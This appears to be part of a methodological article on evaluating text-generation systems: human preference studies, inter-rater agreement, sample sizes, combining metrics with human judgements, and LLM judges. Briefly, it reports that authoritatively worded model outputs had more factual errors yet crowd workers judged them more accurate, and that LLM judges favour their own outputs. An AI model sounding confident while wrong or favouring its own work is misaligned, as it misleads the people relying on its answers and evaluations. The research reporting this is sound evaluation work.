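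Replacing BERTScore with a newer method doesn't guarantee close agreement with readers' overall choices. *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation* (2026) examines long research reports that language models write from many sources. Overall scores given by language models matched people's preferences 65.0% of the time when those people had some expertise in the field, and 57.3% when they were specialists. Agreement was higher when models and people judged one narrow point, reaching 75% on whether the citations supported the text. An overall choice depends on what each reader thinks matters most, and specialists may weigh things that the automatic score doesn't include.

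## How far human preferences can be trusted, and how many comparisons are needed

Preference experiments treat readers' choices as the standard that metrics should meet, but a preference for one text over another doesn't show that either is true. Suppose judges compare two sentences from the council example, "On Monday, councillors voted the plan down" and "The city council approved the plan on Monday". Both read well, and judges can't tell which one is wrong unless they have the German original and check the sentences against it.

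### Confident errors, long answers and formatting

Many judges check the accuracy of a text too little or not at all. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023), crowd workers judged texts that language models wrote for three kinds of request: summarizing a news article, describing a product and explaining how to do something. One group rated overall quality from 1 to 5 by whatever criteria they thought important, and another group marked ten kinds of error. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality rating most, while factual errors and misrepresentations of the input lowered it much less.

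In a second experiment, the researchers told the models to sound either authoritative or unsure. Crowd workers marked the errors again, and the researchers carefully checked a smaller sample themselves.

| Tone the model was told to use | Factual errors according to crowd workers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious and uncertain | 7.1% of texts | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
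| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The researchers found the authoritative texts the least accurate, although the crowd workers thought they were the most accurate. The researchers' ranking is uncertain because they checked only about 50 to 60 texts per row, but the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is far too large to be chance.

Part of that gap may exist because Hosking and colleagues generally took the crowd workers' most common answer, so an error that only one worker in four noticed would not be counted. The crowd workers also spent little time on the task. They were supposed to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google, but they earned £0.60 for two texts, and the reported median pay of over £13 an hour implies that they typically spent less than three minutes on both. The experts who compared long answers for Xu, Song and colleagues spent more than five times as long on each pair.

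Ratings of assertiveness and overall quality had a correlation of 0.68. This doesn't prove that tone changed the quality ratings, because good answers may also sound more assertive. Still, people who compare a confident system with a cautious one are partly comparing their tone.

Length raises the same difficulty. In Hosking and colleagues' data, quality ratings rose with length until the answers became repetitive. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which compares spoken dialogue systems, found that human judges significantly favoured longer responses, with a measured bias of 12.9%, but were hardly affected by the order of the responses. A longer response may contain more useful information, so favouring it isn't always a mistake. Researchers can find out how much length matters by comparing a system's win rate over all pairs with its win rate over pairs of similar length.

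There is much less evidence on formatting. *Judging the Judges* (2026) showed two people 30 pairs of responses in which one response used formatting such as headings, bullet points and bold type. They chose the formatted response in 57% of 60 verdicts. Even if all 60 verdicts were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from 44% to 69%, so the result is consistent with either a clear preference for formatting or none. In a practical study, judges should see the texts as users will see them.

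### Asking about meaning or accuracy instead

Researchers should ask judges which output they prefer overall when several outputs are correct and the aim is to please readers. But overall preferences are a poor way to find out whether a metric scores paraphrases too low, because a paraphrase can keep the full meaning and still lose for being clumsy. To test the metric, researchers should show judges the source text or the reference and ask whether the candidate means the same thing, and what it adds, leaves out or changes.

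Factual accuracy needs a separate question whenever an error would do more harm than an awkward sentence, as in medical summaries or legal advice. One workable procedure is to have qualified people check accuracy first, then ask readers for a preference only where both texts passed. The results should include the pass rates as well as the win rate, since a system that fails often could otherwise look good on the few texts that remain.

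If possible, different people should rate overall quality and check for errors, because each task can influence the other. Hosking and colleagues paired some requests with answers to different requests. An answer about sloe gin is no less true when the request was about a news article, but crowd workers marked more factual errors in the mismatched answers, apparently because their poor opinion of the whole text affected their judgement of its facts. Checking for errors also affected overall ratings. When people had to look for specific errors before giving an overall rating, their ratings followed those errors more closely than the ratings of people who had not seen the list of errors.

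### Setting up the comparison

Suppose a city wants to choose between two programs that summarize council minutes for residents. Both programs should summarize the same minutes, because some are much harder to summarize than others, and those minutes should be drawn at random from the kind residents read. Judges shouldn't know which program wrote which summary. The order of the two summaries should be random for every pair and every judge, or a habit of picking the first text will look like a preference for one program.

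Judges also need a tie option for when neither summary is better. Without one, they have to guess when they see no difference, and the guesses pull the win rate towards 50%. Separating ties into "both good" and "both bad" helps too, because the two mean very different things to the city.

The instructions to raters should state a purpose, such as "You missed the meeting and want to know what the council decided", because changing the purpose can reverse which summary they prefer. Residents are the right people to judge whether a summary is clear and useful, but someone who knows council procedure should check it against the minutes.

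Human preferences depend as much on what the judges see as on who they are. When Shaib and colleagues compared GPT-4, FlanT5 and StableLM, their interface had proofreaders rank the summaries on one page and showed them the article only on the next. This order suits a question about general preference, because readers usually see a summary before the article, but proofreaders can't judge which summary best captures the main details of an article they haven't read.

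A few trick items show whether people are paying attention. The misplaced answers served this purpose for Hosking and colleagues, and crowd workers rated them below the proper answers over 97% of the time. Such precautions are rare. Mei and colleagues found that 6% of the papers they read filtered out unreliable data and 22% described any procedure for ensuring the quality of the judgements. Only about half reported the guidelines the judges received.

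Researchers should also choose the main question, the number of comparisons and the statistical test before they collect any data. Testing the results as they come in and stopping once the difference is significant makes a false finding more likely. If two systems are equally good, testing at five evenly spaced points instead of once raises the chance of a false finding from 5% to about 14%.

### Agreement between judges

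At least some of the pairs should go to several judges, so that researchers can measure how far they agree. Raw agreement is hard to interpret because two people who flip coins will agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

If two judges pick the same summary 70% of the time and chance would give 50%, kappa is 0.20 / 0.50 = 0.40.

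Kappa and its alternatives can give very different values when judges are looking for something rare. Suppose two people each mark factual errors in 5 of 100 texts, but never in the same ones. They agree on the other 90 texts, so raw agreement is 90%. Chance agreement is 0.95² + 0.05² = 0.905, and kappa is −0.05, which correctly reflects that they marked no errors in common. Gwet's AC1, another common measure, estimates chance agreement as 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095, which gives a value of 0.89. Hosking and colleagues used AC1 and report 0.94 for refusals and 0.64 for factual errors, the lowest of their error types. Even 0.64 may overstate agreement, because the crowd workers marked so few texts as false.

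Shaib and colleagues used kappa to measure agreement between proofreaders. For factual errors in the CNN summaries, it was 0.52, 0.25 and 0.13 for the three pairs of proofreaders, and for writing quality it ranged from −0.08 to 0.54. To explain the disagreement, they suggest that people may differ in how much vagueness they tolerate, and that checking facts is tiring.

Low agreement can come from careless judges, vague instructions or a real difference in taste. Better instructions help when the instructions were vague, but not when tastes differ. If half the residents want short summaries and half want detailed ones, low agreement is the correct finding, and the city may want to offer both. Only 46% of the papers that Mei and colleagues read reported agreement. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation practice, cites a review of ten years of agreement figures in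 which almost all studies failed tests of reliability.

### The number of comparisons

The number of comparisons depends mainly on how large a difference the study has to detect. Let p be the share of comparisons that the better system would win in the long run. If the comparisons are independent and there are no ties, the number needed is approximately

n = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(p(1 − p))) / (p − 0.5)]²

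The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, which wrongly finds a difference in 5% of studies of equally good systems. The 0.84 comes from a power of 80%, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of the assumed size. For p = 0.6, the formula gives (0.98 + 0.41) / 0.10 = 13.9, and squaring that gives 194.

| True win rate | Independent comparisons needed |
|---|---|
| 55% | 783 |
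| 60% | 194 |
| 65% | 85 |
| 70% | 47 |
| 80% | 20 |

Halving the win rate's margin above 50% roughly quadruples the number of comparisons needed, so the city should start from the smallest difference that would change its decision. If it would switch programs only for a win rate of at least 60%, it doesn't need to pay for 783 comparisons.

*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card et al., 2020) shows why small studies are unreliable. If 65% of people prefer system B, a sample of 100 people will show a significant difference over 80% of the time, but a sample of 25 will do so only about 30% of the time. With 25 people, a result is significant only if at least 18 (72%) choose the same system, so every significant result in B's favour overstates the true 65%.

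None of the papers Mei and colleagues read used this kind of calculation, called a power analysis, to choose its sample size. The median sample of 170 would be enough to detect a win rate of about 61% if it consisted of independent comparisons.

Rating scales have the same problem. Card and colleagues collected 117 comparisons of ratings from papers at a 2019 conference and found that 69% used 100 texts or fewer. They then simulated such studies with realistic variation between texts and between raters. The most common design, 100 texts with three raters each, had too little power unless the true difference was at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.8 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Even when they assumed little variation, detecting a difference of 0.2 points on the 1-to-5 scale with 100 texts took ten or more ratings per text. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* adds that good systems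 may differ less often or more subtly, so studies need to grow as systems improve.

A study that finds no significant difference hasn't shown that the programs are equal. If one program wins 52 of 100 comparisons, the 95% interval for its true win rate runs from about 42% to 62%. To show that the true rate is within 5 points of 50%, the city would need at least 385 comparisons, even if the observed rate were exactly 50%.

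### When 50 inputs are enough

These figures seem to conflict with Shaib and colleagues' conclusion that 50 inputs are enough to show which summarization model people prefer. From the 100 articles they used per news collection, they drew 1,000 random samples of 50 and recalculated the win rates. For every pair of models, the same model won in all 1,000 samples as in the full 100 articles. With samples of 25, there were two cases where at least one sample gave the opposite result.

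The conclusion holds for large differences. On the CNN articles, proofreaders preferred GPT-4's summary to StableLM's 79% of the time. By the formula, 21 independent comparisons are enough to detect a win rate that high, and 50 are enough to detect any win rate above about 69%.

It doesn't fit small differences in win rate. StableLM beat FlanT5 on the CNN articles with a win rate of 54%, which would take more than 1,200 comparisons to detect. If each article counts as one win or loss, a random sample of 50 should put StableLM below 50% about 24% of the time, so it is hard to see how all 1,000 samples could have agreed in this case. Averaging the choices of three proofreaders would make reversals rarer but wouldn't eliminate them.

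Resampling from the same 100 articles also understates the uncertainty. A win rate of 54% on 100 articles is compatible with a true rate from 44% to 64%. But win rates in samples drawn from those articles cluster around 54%, whatever the true rate is. If the 100 articles happened to favour the weaker model, most samples of 50 would favour it too, and the agreement would look like confirmation. Every sample also relies on the same judges, three for the CNN and Newsroom articles and only one for the BBC articles.

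Shaib and colleagues' rule is more reasonable for someone who only needs to pick a model and would lose little by picking the slightly worse one. If the true win rate is 60%, the better model will win more than half of 50 independent comparisons 90% of the time, though the result often won't be statistically significant. At a true win rate of 55%, this falls to about 71%.

Larger studies are affordable at their rates. Each proofreader earned $325 for reading 100 articles and ranking three summaries of each, which took 10 to 13 hours. One judgement on each of 194 articles would therefore cost about $630.

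### Ties and repeated judgements

Ties reduce the number of comparisons that count towards the test. Suppose program A wins 80 of 200 comparisons, B wins 50, and judges call the other 70 a tie. The usual approach is to test only the 130 decisive ones, just as McNemar's test, which Card and colleagues recommend for comparing classifiers, uses only the items on which two models differ. Here

z = (80 − 50) / √130 = 2.63,

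which gives a p-value of 0.009. The win rate among decisive comparisons is 62%, but it would be misleading to report that figure alone when more than a third of the judgements were ties. "A 40%, B 25%, no difference 35%" is clearer. Some researchers count each tie as half a win, which gives A 57.5%. This is a fair summary of the result, but a test that treats it as 115 wins in 200 ordinary comparisons gives a p-value of 0.03, which is too cautious.

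Ties also belong in the planning. If the city expects 35% ties, it needs about 300 comparisons to end up with 194 decisive ones.

Three judgements of the same pair are worth less than three judgements of different pairs, because the judges respond to the same two texts. If m people judge each pair and the correlation between their choices is ρ, then T judgements are worth about

T / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

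independent ones. When the systems are roughly level and judges agree 70% of the time, ρ is 0.4. Three judges on 100 pairs then produce 300 judgements that are worth about 167.

When each person makes many judgements, treating every vote as independent can overstate the evidence about people in general. Suppose five residents compare 40 pairs each, and program A wins 75%, 70%, 60%, 50% and 45% of their votes, or 60% overall. If the city treats the 200 votes as independent, the p-value is 0.005. A t-test on the five residents' win rates gives 0.15. The first analysis can support a claim about these five people, but a claim about residents in general needs the second, because five other residents might prefer the other program.

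The uncertainty comes from three sources:

variance of the win rate ≈ V₁ / inputs + V₂ / judges + V₃ / judgements

V₁ reflects how much the preference varies between inputs, V₂ how much it varies between judges, and V₃ the remaining noise. More minutes from the same five residents will shrink the first and third terms but not the second.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, measured how significance tests change when researchers ignore which person gave each rating. They used safety ratings of 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by the same 123 people, to simulate two systems, one that matched the human ratings and one with 30% of its responses randomly changed. In a test based on majority votes with 5,000 ratings, the p-value was 0.019 when they ignored the raters' identities and 0.045 when they kept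 each person's ratings together. The effect was larger for social media comments that groups of people had rated in batches of 20. Keeping each person's ratings together raised the smallest number of ratings that reached significance from 500 to 2,500, although the study tried only a few sizes in that range.

Their method, a bootstrap, also works for preferences. A program draws judges and inputs separately, at random with replacement, recalculates the win rate, and repeats this a thousand times or more. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. Card and colleagues recommend a mixed-effects model, a regression that estimates the variation between judges and between texts. Neither method makes up for having only a few judges, because five people are too few to show much about how people differ.

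Pandita et al. and Card et al. both advise collecting more judgements per item. For a simple win rate, though, it is usually better to recruit more people and give them different inputs, with enough overlap to measure agreement. The city would learn more from 300 judgements on 300 pairs than from 300 on 100 pairs, as long as the number of judges is the same.

### Repeating human evaluations

Repeating a human evaluation with new people is a good way to test whether it can be trusted. Belz, Thomson and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 ReproNLP Shared Task on Reproducibility of Evaluations in NLP*, report on the fifth organized round of such repeats since 2021. The results vary widely. Arvan and Parde, in *ReproHum*, repeated an evaluation of how well paraphrase generators preserve meaning and found strong agreement with the original results. Dinkar, Abercrombie and Rieser, in *ReproHum #0927-03*,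 repeated a comparison of how fluent machine-written continuations were and couldn't reproduce the original results. Their participants were more inclined than the original ones to prefer one of the responses.

Judgements of meaning are plausibly easier to reproduce than judgements of fluency, since judges can check meaning against another text, but two studies are far too few to establish this.

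A failed repetition doesn't always mean that the original study was wrong. If the original only just reached significance, an exact repeat of the same size has about a 50% chance of reaching it again, even if the first estimate was exactly right. Pooling the two sets of judgements gives more information than counting one success and one failure.

Many evaluations can't be repeated faithfully because researchers don't report enough about them. Mei and colleagues checked papers for 20 details, such as the number of judges, their pay and their instructions, and more than half of the papers gave seven or fewer. When Dinkar and colleagues tried to repeat a study, they had limited information about it and no access to its participants' individual responses. Card and colleagues recommend publishing these responses in anonymized form, which lets other researchers check whether a result depends on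 one or two judges.

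## Using automatic scores and human comparisons together

A city that can pay for 300 human comparisons of its two summary programs can also score thousands of summaries automatically at almost no cost. It can report those scores next to the human result, use them to choose which summaries people read, or combine them with the human choices in a single estimate. Choosing summaries by score easily distorts the result. A combined estimate avoids this distortion, but so far it has usually saved fewer human comparisons than hoped.

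### Reporting both results

Oliva and colleagues recommend using several complementary evaluations instead of looking for one perfect metric. Each result should be reported in its own units. For example, "Program A won 58% of 300 comparisons (95% interval 52% to 64%), and its average BERTScore was 0.004 lower" is more informative than any average of the two numbers.

When the two results disagree, as they do here, someone should read a random sample of the pairs in which people chose the lower-scoring summary. If most of the chosen summaries are good rewordings, or add correct details that the reference leaves out, the metric scored them too low. If the rejected summaries were more accurate and the readers didn't notice, the human result is doubtful.

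Agreement between automatic scores and human comparisons is weaker evidence of quality than it seems. Readers often prefer longer texts, and longer texts also tend to have higher recall against a reference. A program can therefore do better on both measures because its texts are longer, even if they are no better.

### Letting the scores choose what people read

*The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018) provides data on what would happen if evaluators treated low-scoring outputs as failures and showed people only the rest. Crowd workers checked 1,455 different answers that several systems had given to questions from MS MARCO, a question-answering dataset.

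| | ROUGE-L above 0.5 | ROUGE-L below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 285 | 815 |
| Incorrect answers | 19 | 336 |

People who read only the high-scoring answers would find 94% of them correct, but only 76% of all the answers are correct. They would also miss 815 of the 1,100 correct answers. One missed answer defined onomatopoeia as naming a thing "by a vocal imitation of the sound associated with it" and scored 0.23 because the reference used other words. Wrong answers can also score high. Asked when a pregnant woman can first feel the fetus move, two systems answered "37 to 41 weeks" and scored a perfect 1 because the reference contained the same mistake.

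Filtering by score also distorts comparisons between systems. The filter removes more good answers from a system that rewords freely than from one that stays close to the reference's phrasing, so the metric's bias carries over into the human evaluation.

Automatic scores can safely guide which outputs people read if every output has a known, nonzero chance of being selected. Weighting can correct for unequal chances, but not for outputs that had no chance. Suppose people read half of the 304 high-scoring answers and a quarter of the 1,151 low-scoring ones. A plain average would put the share of correct answers at about 79%, because high-scoring answers are overrepresented in the sample. Counting each high-scoring answer twice and each low-scoring one four times corrects the estimate to 76%.

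Websites that rank language models by users' votes often choose which models to compare next based on earlier votes, for example by pairing models that are close in the ranking. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) shows that ignoring how the pairs were chosen can give the wrong ranking even with unlimited votes, because the pairs that come up most often have the most influence. Its method weights each vote by one divided by the probability that the site would choose that pair.

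### Combining both in one estimate

Suppose the city draws 300 items at random for people to judge and, by chance, gets items on which program A does unusually well. The city can't tell this from the human result alone. But it has automatic scores for every item, so it can check whether A's scores are higher in the sample than overall and correct the human result accordingly.

Statisticians call this technique control variates, and Chaganty and colleagues applied it to generated text. If people judge n randomly chosen items out of N, and the metric scores all N, the estimate is

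estimate = H(n) − λ × [M(n) − M(N)]

H(n) is the average human judgement on the n items, M(n) is the metric's average on the same items, and M(N) is its average on all N items. The number λ sets the strength of the correction. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses essentially the same formula for averages and extends the idea to other quantities, such as regression coefficients.

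Random sampling protects the estimate from the metric's bias. Because the n items are a random sample, M(n) and M(N) are equal on average, so the correction averages zero however bad the metric is. For example, a metric that takes 20 points off every paraphrase lowers M(n) and M(N) by the same amount on average, so the loss cancels out of the correction.

The benefit is a smaller random error. If N is much larger than n, M(N) is practically a fixed number, and the variance of the estimate is

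variance = (1/n) × [σ_H² − 2λρσ_Hσ_M + λ²σ_M²]

Here σ_H and σ_M are the standard deviations of the human judgements and the metric's scores, and ρ is the correlation between them across items. The expression is smallest when λ = ρσ_H / σ_M. Substituting that value gives

variance = (σ_H² / n) × (1 − ρ²)

The first factor is the variance of the human average alone, so using the metric multiplies that variance by 1 − ρ². Without the metric, the city would need n / (1 − ρ²) human judgements to reach the same precision.

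| Correlation ρ | What 100 human comparisons are worth |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 104 |
| 0.46 | 127 |
| 0.6 | 156 |
| 0.8 | 278 |
| 0.9 | 526 |

The gain depends on the square of the correlation, so a mediocre metric helps very little. It also depends on having many more scored items (N) than judged ones (n). Otherwise the factor is 1 − ρ² × (1 − n/N), and there is no gain if people judge every item. Chaganty and colleagues prove that no other unbiased estimate based on the same judgements and scores has a lower worst-case variance. Without further assumptions, a better formula therefore won't help, and either the metric has to improve or the human judgements have to become less noisy.

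The original form of prediction-powered inference sets λ to 1. If the metric and the human judgements have equal standard deviations, this multiplies the variance by 2 − 2ρ, so a metric with a correlation below 0.5 makes the estimate worse than using the human judgements alone. A later version, PPI++, estimates the best λ from the data. Using the same judgements to choose λ and compute the estimate adds a slight bias, but this bias shrinks faster than the random error as n grows.

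### Working it out for a win rate

For a win rate, the human judgement of a pair of outputs is 1 if the person prefers program A's, 0 if they prefer program B's, and 0.5 for a tie. The metric's value for the pair is the score of A's output minus the score of B's.

Say the city has 3,000 items and people compare the two summaries of 300 of them. They prefer A 54% of the time. On those 300 items A's BERTScore is on average 0.001 lower than B's, and on all 3,000 it is 0.004 lower. If the score differences have a standard deviation of 0.05, the human choices have one of 0.5, and the correlation is 0.46, then λ = 0.46 × 0.5 / 0.05 = 4.6. The combined estimate is

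0.54 − 4.6 × [−0.001 − (−0.004)] = 0.526

BERTScore favours B on average, perhaps because A paraphrases more, but this doesn't count against A because the correction uses only how A scored in the sample compared with the whole set, and A scored slightly better in the sample. The 95% interval narrows from ±5.7 points to ±5.1, about what 370 human comparisons would give without BERTScore.

The 0.46 is borrowed from Palani and Setlur's study of assistants that explain charts, where it was BERTScore's correlation with two experts' ratings of single responses. The correlation with choices between two similar summaries may be much lower. If a metric does no more than name a winner, and each system wins half the time according to both the metric and the people, then

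ρ = 2 × agreement − 1

BERTScore matched the experts' choice between two long answers 57% of the time. By this formula, that is a correlation of 0.14, so adding BERTScore to 100 human comparisons makes them as informative as 102. The size of the score difference may be somewhat more informative than its sign, but the city should measure the correlation on its own data before planning to use fewer human comparisons.

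### Savings measured so far

Chaganty and colleagues tested the method on about 10,000 human judgements of summaries and answers, using ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR and a measure based on sentence vectors. The method reduced the number of judgements needed by only 7% to 13%.

Disagreement between people was part of the reason. Let γ be the variance that comes from people judging the same text differently, divided by the variance in quality between texts. One hundred judgements are then worth

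100 × (1 + γ) / (1 − ρ² + γ)

where ρ is the metric's correlation with the average opinion of many people. For ratings of a summary's overall quality, γ was 1.00. With that much noise, even a perfect metric could only double the value of the human judgements, and a correlation of 0.46 would make 100 of them worth 112. The figure of 127 applies only if 0.46 is the correlation with single people's judgements. Published correlations often use the average of several raters, so they make the method look better than it is for a study with one judgement per item.

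Chaganty and colleagues reduced γ to 0.36 by asking workers to correct each summary and measuring how much the workers changed. But corrections cost about $0.40 per summary, compared with $0.15 for ratings.

Later studies replaced the similarity metrics with language models. Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025), in *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, estimated win rates for pairs of models on human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where website visitors vote between two models' responses, and MT-Bench, a smaller set of conversations. They tried both GPT-4 and reward models as automatic evaluators.

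| Automatic evaluator | Human comparisons saved, Chatbot Arena | Human comparisons saved, MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 12.2% | 11.9% |
| ArmoRM-8B (reward model) | 12.2% | 9.6% |
| Skywork-8B (reward model) | 8.3% | 7.5% |
| Skywork-8B, further trained on human comparisons | 24.8% | 12.6% |

The extra training used only comparisons between other models, so a site could train the evaluator on old votes and then use it on new models. The best result was a 24.8% saving, meaning that 100 human comparisons gave as much information as 133 would without the evaluator. Zhou and colleagues found that the correlation predicted the actual saving almost perfectly, so a small pilot can show whether the method is worth using.

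Using a newer judge doesn't guarantee that fewer human comparisons are needed. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) had GPT-5.2 judge 39,716 comparisons from the Arena website, leaving out ties. It agreed with the human voters 68.3% of the time. They then estimated how often one model, GPT-4-1106-Preview, beat its rivals. On those comparisons the judge agreed with people 72.1% of the time, but people preferred GPT-4-1106-Preview in 76% of them, so always picking that model would have matched their choices more often. The correlation between the judge's choices and people's was only 0.18, enough to reduce the number of human comparisons needed by about 3%. Consistent with that, PPI++ brought only a marginal improvement.

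Xu and Sun got a larger improvement by using the judge selectively. They trained a classifier to predict from the prompt and the two responses whether GPT-5.2 would agree with people, and corrected the estimate using only the verdicts that passed this filter. This is safe because the same filter applies to the items that people judged and to those they didn't. The classifier learns from human choices, so the approach suits teams that have already collected them.

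Sargent and colleagues combine a judge's predictions with their weighting for unequal selection and give the judge a separate weight for each pair of models. In simulations, the added precision let a site run expensive comparisons less often and cut evaluation costs by up to 53%. They also prove that if the chance of asking people about a pair shrinks towards zero, no well-behaved estimate of that pair's win rate can keep improving at the usual pace, where four times as many rounds halve the error. The only exception is when the judge predicts every individual human choice perfectly.

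### HUSE: adding what human readers can't see

*Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation* (Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang, 2019) combines human and automatic evaluation to measure both the quality and the variety of a system's output. Human readers can tell whether a sentence is good, but not whether the system writes nearly the same sentence every time. A system that copied good sentences from its training data could do very well in a preference experiment.

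Their measure, HUSE, depends on how hard it is to tell a system's texts from human ones. Suppose a coin flip decides whether a text comes from a person or from the model. The probability that a person wrote it is

p(human) = p_ref / (p_ref + p_model)

where p_ref is the probability that a person would write this text for this input, and p_model is the probability that the model would. The best possible guesser therefore needs only these two numbers. Many models can supply p_model directly. To estimate p_ref, Hashimoto and colleagues had 20 crowd workers rate how typical each sentence was on a scale from 1 to 5. On comments from Reddit, the average rating had a correlation of 0.92 with the logarithm of how often the sentence really occurred.

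The HUSE calculation plots 100 human and 100 machine sentences by their average rating and by the model's log-probability divided by sentence length. A simple classifier then predicts whether each sentence is human or machine-written from its 16 nearest neighbours. HUSE is twice the classifier's error rate, so 1 means that the classifier does no better than chance and 0 means that it is always right. Repeating the calculation with the ratings alone gives a quality score, HUSE-Q. The diversity score is HUSE-D = 1 + HUSE − HUSE-Q.

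| | HUSE-Q (quality) | HUSE-D (diversity) | HUSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, normal sampling | 0.58 | 0.95 | 0.53 |
| Summaries, favouring probable words | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Chat replies, normal sampling | 0.56 | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| Chat replies, favouring probable words | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

Restricting the summarizer to more probable words raised its quality score to 0.92, so judges alone would have called the change a great improvement. But the summarizer now covered much less of the range of summaries that people write, and its overall score fell by half.

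HUSE never compares a candidate with the reference for the same input, so it doesn't penalize a paraphrase for departing from the reference's wording. A low HUSE proves that a system's output differs from human writing, but a high one doesn't prove that they are the same, because a classifier with more information might distinguish the two better. HUSE also takes 4,000 ratings per system at this sample size and needs the model's probabilities, which companies don't always provide. Diversity matters for a program that chats or writes stories, but hardly matters for the city's summaries, where one good version per meeting is enough.

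### Language models as judges

An LLM judge usually complements human readers better than BERTScore does, mainly because it can work without a reference. A pairwise prompt contains the input, the two responses and a question such as "Which is better?" Xu and Sun instructed GPT-5.2 to answer with just "A" or "B". Longer prompts may add a reference, a list of criteria or a request to reason first. According to studies that Oliva and colleagues review, asking for an explanation brings the ratings closer to human ones, but small changes in the prompt can also change the scores.

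The question put to an LLM judge matters as much as the question put to people. *A Practical Guide for Evaluating LLMs and LLM-Reliant Systems* (2025) points out that a judge asked only about fluency may rate a false answer as highly as a true one. It also names biases towards texts in a certain position, long texts, lists, particular styles and the judge's own output.

Order is the easiest of these to deal with. Suppose a judge picks the first text in 10% of cases regardless of content and otherwise judges as people do, and people prefer program A 60% of the time. If A always comes first, it wins 0.9 × 60% + 10% = 64% of comparisons. With random order it wins 59%, which is slightly too close to 50%, but A no longer benefits from its position. Asking the judge twice with the order swapped and counting contradictory verdicts as ties also removes the advantage, but takes twice as many judgements.

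Swapping the order of the two texts doesn't correct a bias toward length, because the longer text is still longer when it comes second. If the judge picks longer texts more often than people do, its verdicts will differ from theirs mainly on pairs of different length.

Self-preference, also called self-enhancement bias, is a model judge's tendency to favour texts written by itself or related models. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) guarded against it by using a judge based on the Qwen model to compare two versions of another model, Gemma, on 900 prompts. A judge from another company's model family may still favour machine-written text in general. The judges that Yazdani and colleagues tested mostly gave a translation a higher score after a language model had paraphrased it.

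A judge can also exaggerate a win rate without favouring either program. If 60% of readers prefer program A's summary on every item, a judge that always picks the majority's choice gives A a win rate of 100%. *Judging with Confidence* trained judges to predict how readers' preferences split, which brought their predicted win rates closer to the human votes.

GPT-5.2 agreed with Arena voters 68% of the time, but this figure is hard to interpret because each comparison has a single vote, and nobody knows how often a second voter would have agreed with the first. In OpenAI's summarization experiments, people agreed with one another between 60% and 71% of the time. A judge that agrees with people 68% of the time may therefore be nearly as good as a person, or clearly worse. To find out, several people would need to judge each item.

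### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) presents the alt-test, a procedure for deciding whether an LLM judge may replace human annotators (the people who label or compare the texts). The test measures whether the judge agrees with a group of annotators about as well as a member of that group does. Researchers need at least three annotators and usually 50 to 100 items.

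The procedure sets one annotator aside and checks, item by item, whether that person or the LLM judge agrees better with the remaining annotators. Let a be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the person, and b the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both. A t-test then checks whether

a > b − ε

The allowance ε reflects the judge's lower cost. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.2 when the annotators are experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers. The test repeats the comparison for every annotator and corrects for multiple tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

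Suppose the judge does better than an annotator on 15 of 100 items, the annotator does better on 20, and they tie on 65. Then a is 0.80 and b is 0.85. With ε at 0.2, the p-value is below 0.01 and the judge wins against this annotator. With ε at 0.1, the p-value is about 0.2 and the judge doesn't win. A judge can therefore pass while being somewhat worse than the people it replaces, so researchers should choose ε before they see the results.

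Calderon and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets. With simple prompts, none passed on MT-Bench, where experts compare two conversations, or on SummEval, where experts rate summaries. When the prompt included four worked examples, two models passed on SummEval. On some datasets, the result also depended on which quality was being rated. On SummEval, for example, most models passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency.

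A judge that fails the test isn't necessarily worse than people, because a small or noisy sample makes it hard for any judge to pass. The MT-Bench data, for example, had only 120 items with about two annotators each.

The alt-test needs the same people to judge the same items, which is often impractical. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws a random set of items and, by default, three human judgements of each. It measures their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance much as kappa does, then replaces one of the three with the LLM's judgement and measures again. By default, the replacement may increase disagreement (1 − alpha) by up to a tenth. If the human alpha is 0.40, disagreement is 0.60 and may rise by 0.06, so the data must show that alpha with the LLM is above 0.34.

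Omar and colleagues tested 18 language models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video, in 201 combinations of model and dataset. The models passed in 35% of the combinations with a standard prompt and in 47% with the best of several prompts for each. Trying five prompts on the same items gives a poor judge five chances to pass, so it is safer to choose the prompt using other items. Success depended mainly on the task, and about 100 items were often enough for the test. Omar and colleagues advise against the test when human alpha is below 0.2, because there is then too little agreement among people for a judge to preserve.

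Passing either test shows that a judge agrees with people on single items, but it doesn't guarantee a correct win rate. Calderon and colleagues prove that when the answers are categories such as "A" or "B", the ideal judge under their test always gives the majority's answer. This can exaggerate a win rate.

### The case for and against replacing people

The best argument for replacing human comparisons with an automatic judge is that small human studies are inaccurate too. When two systems are evenly matched, a study with n human comparisons typically has an error of about 50/√n percentage points. An automatic judge that can process any number of items has almost no random error, so nearly all its error is bias. If that bias is 5 points, the judge is about as accurate as 100 human comparisons, and if it is 2 points, as accurate as 625. The median study in Mei and colleagues' survey used 170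 samples, so a good judge could often do better.

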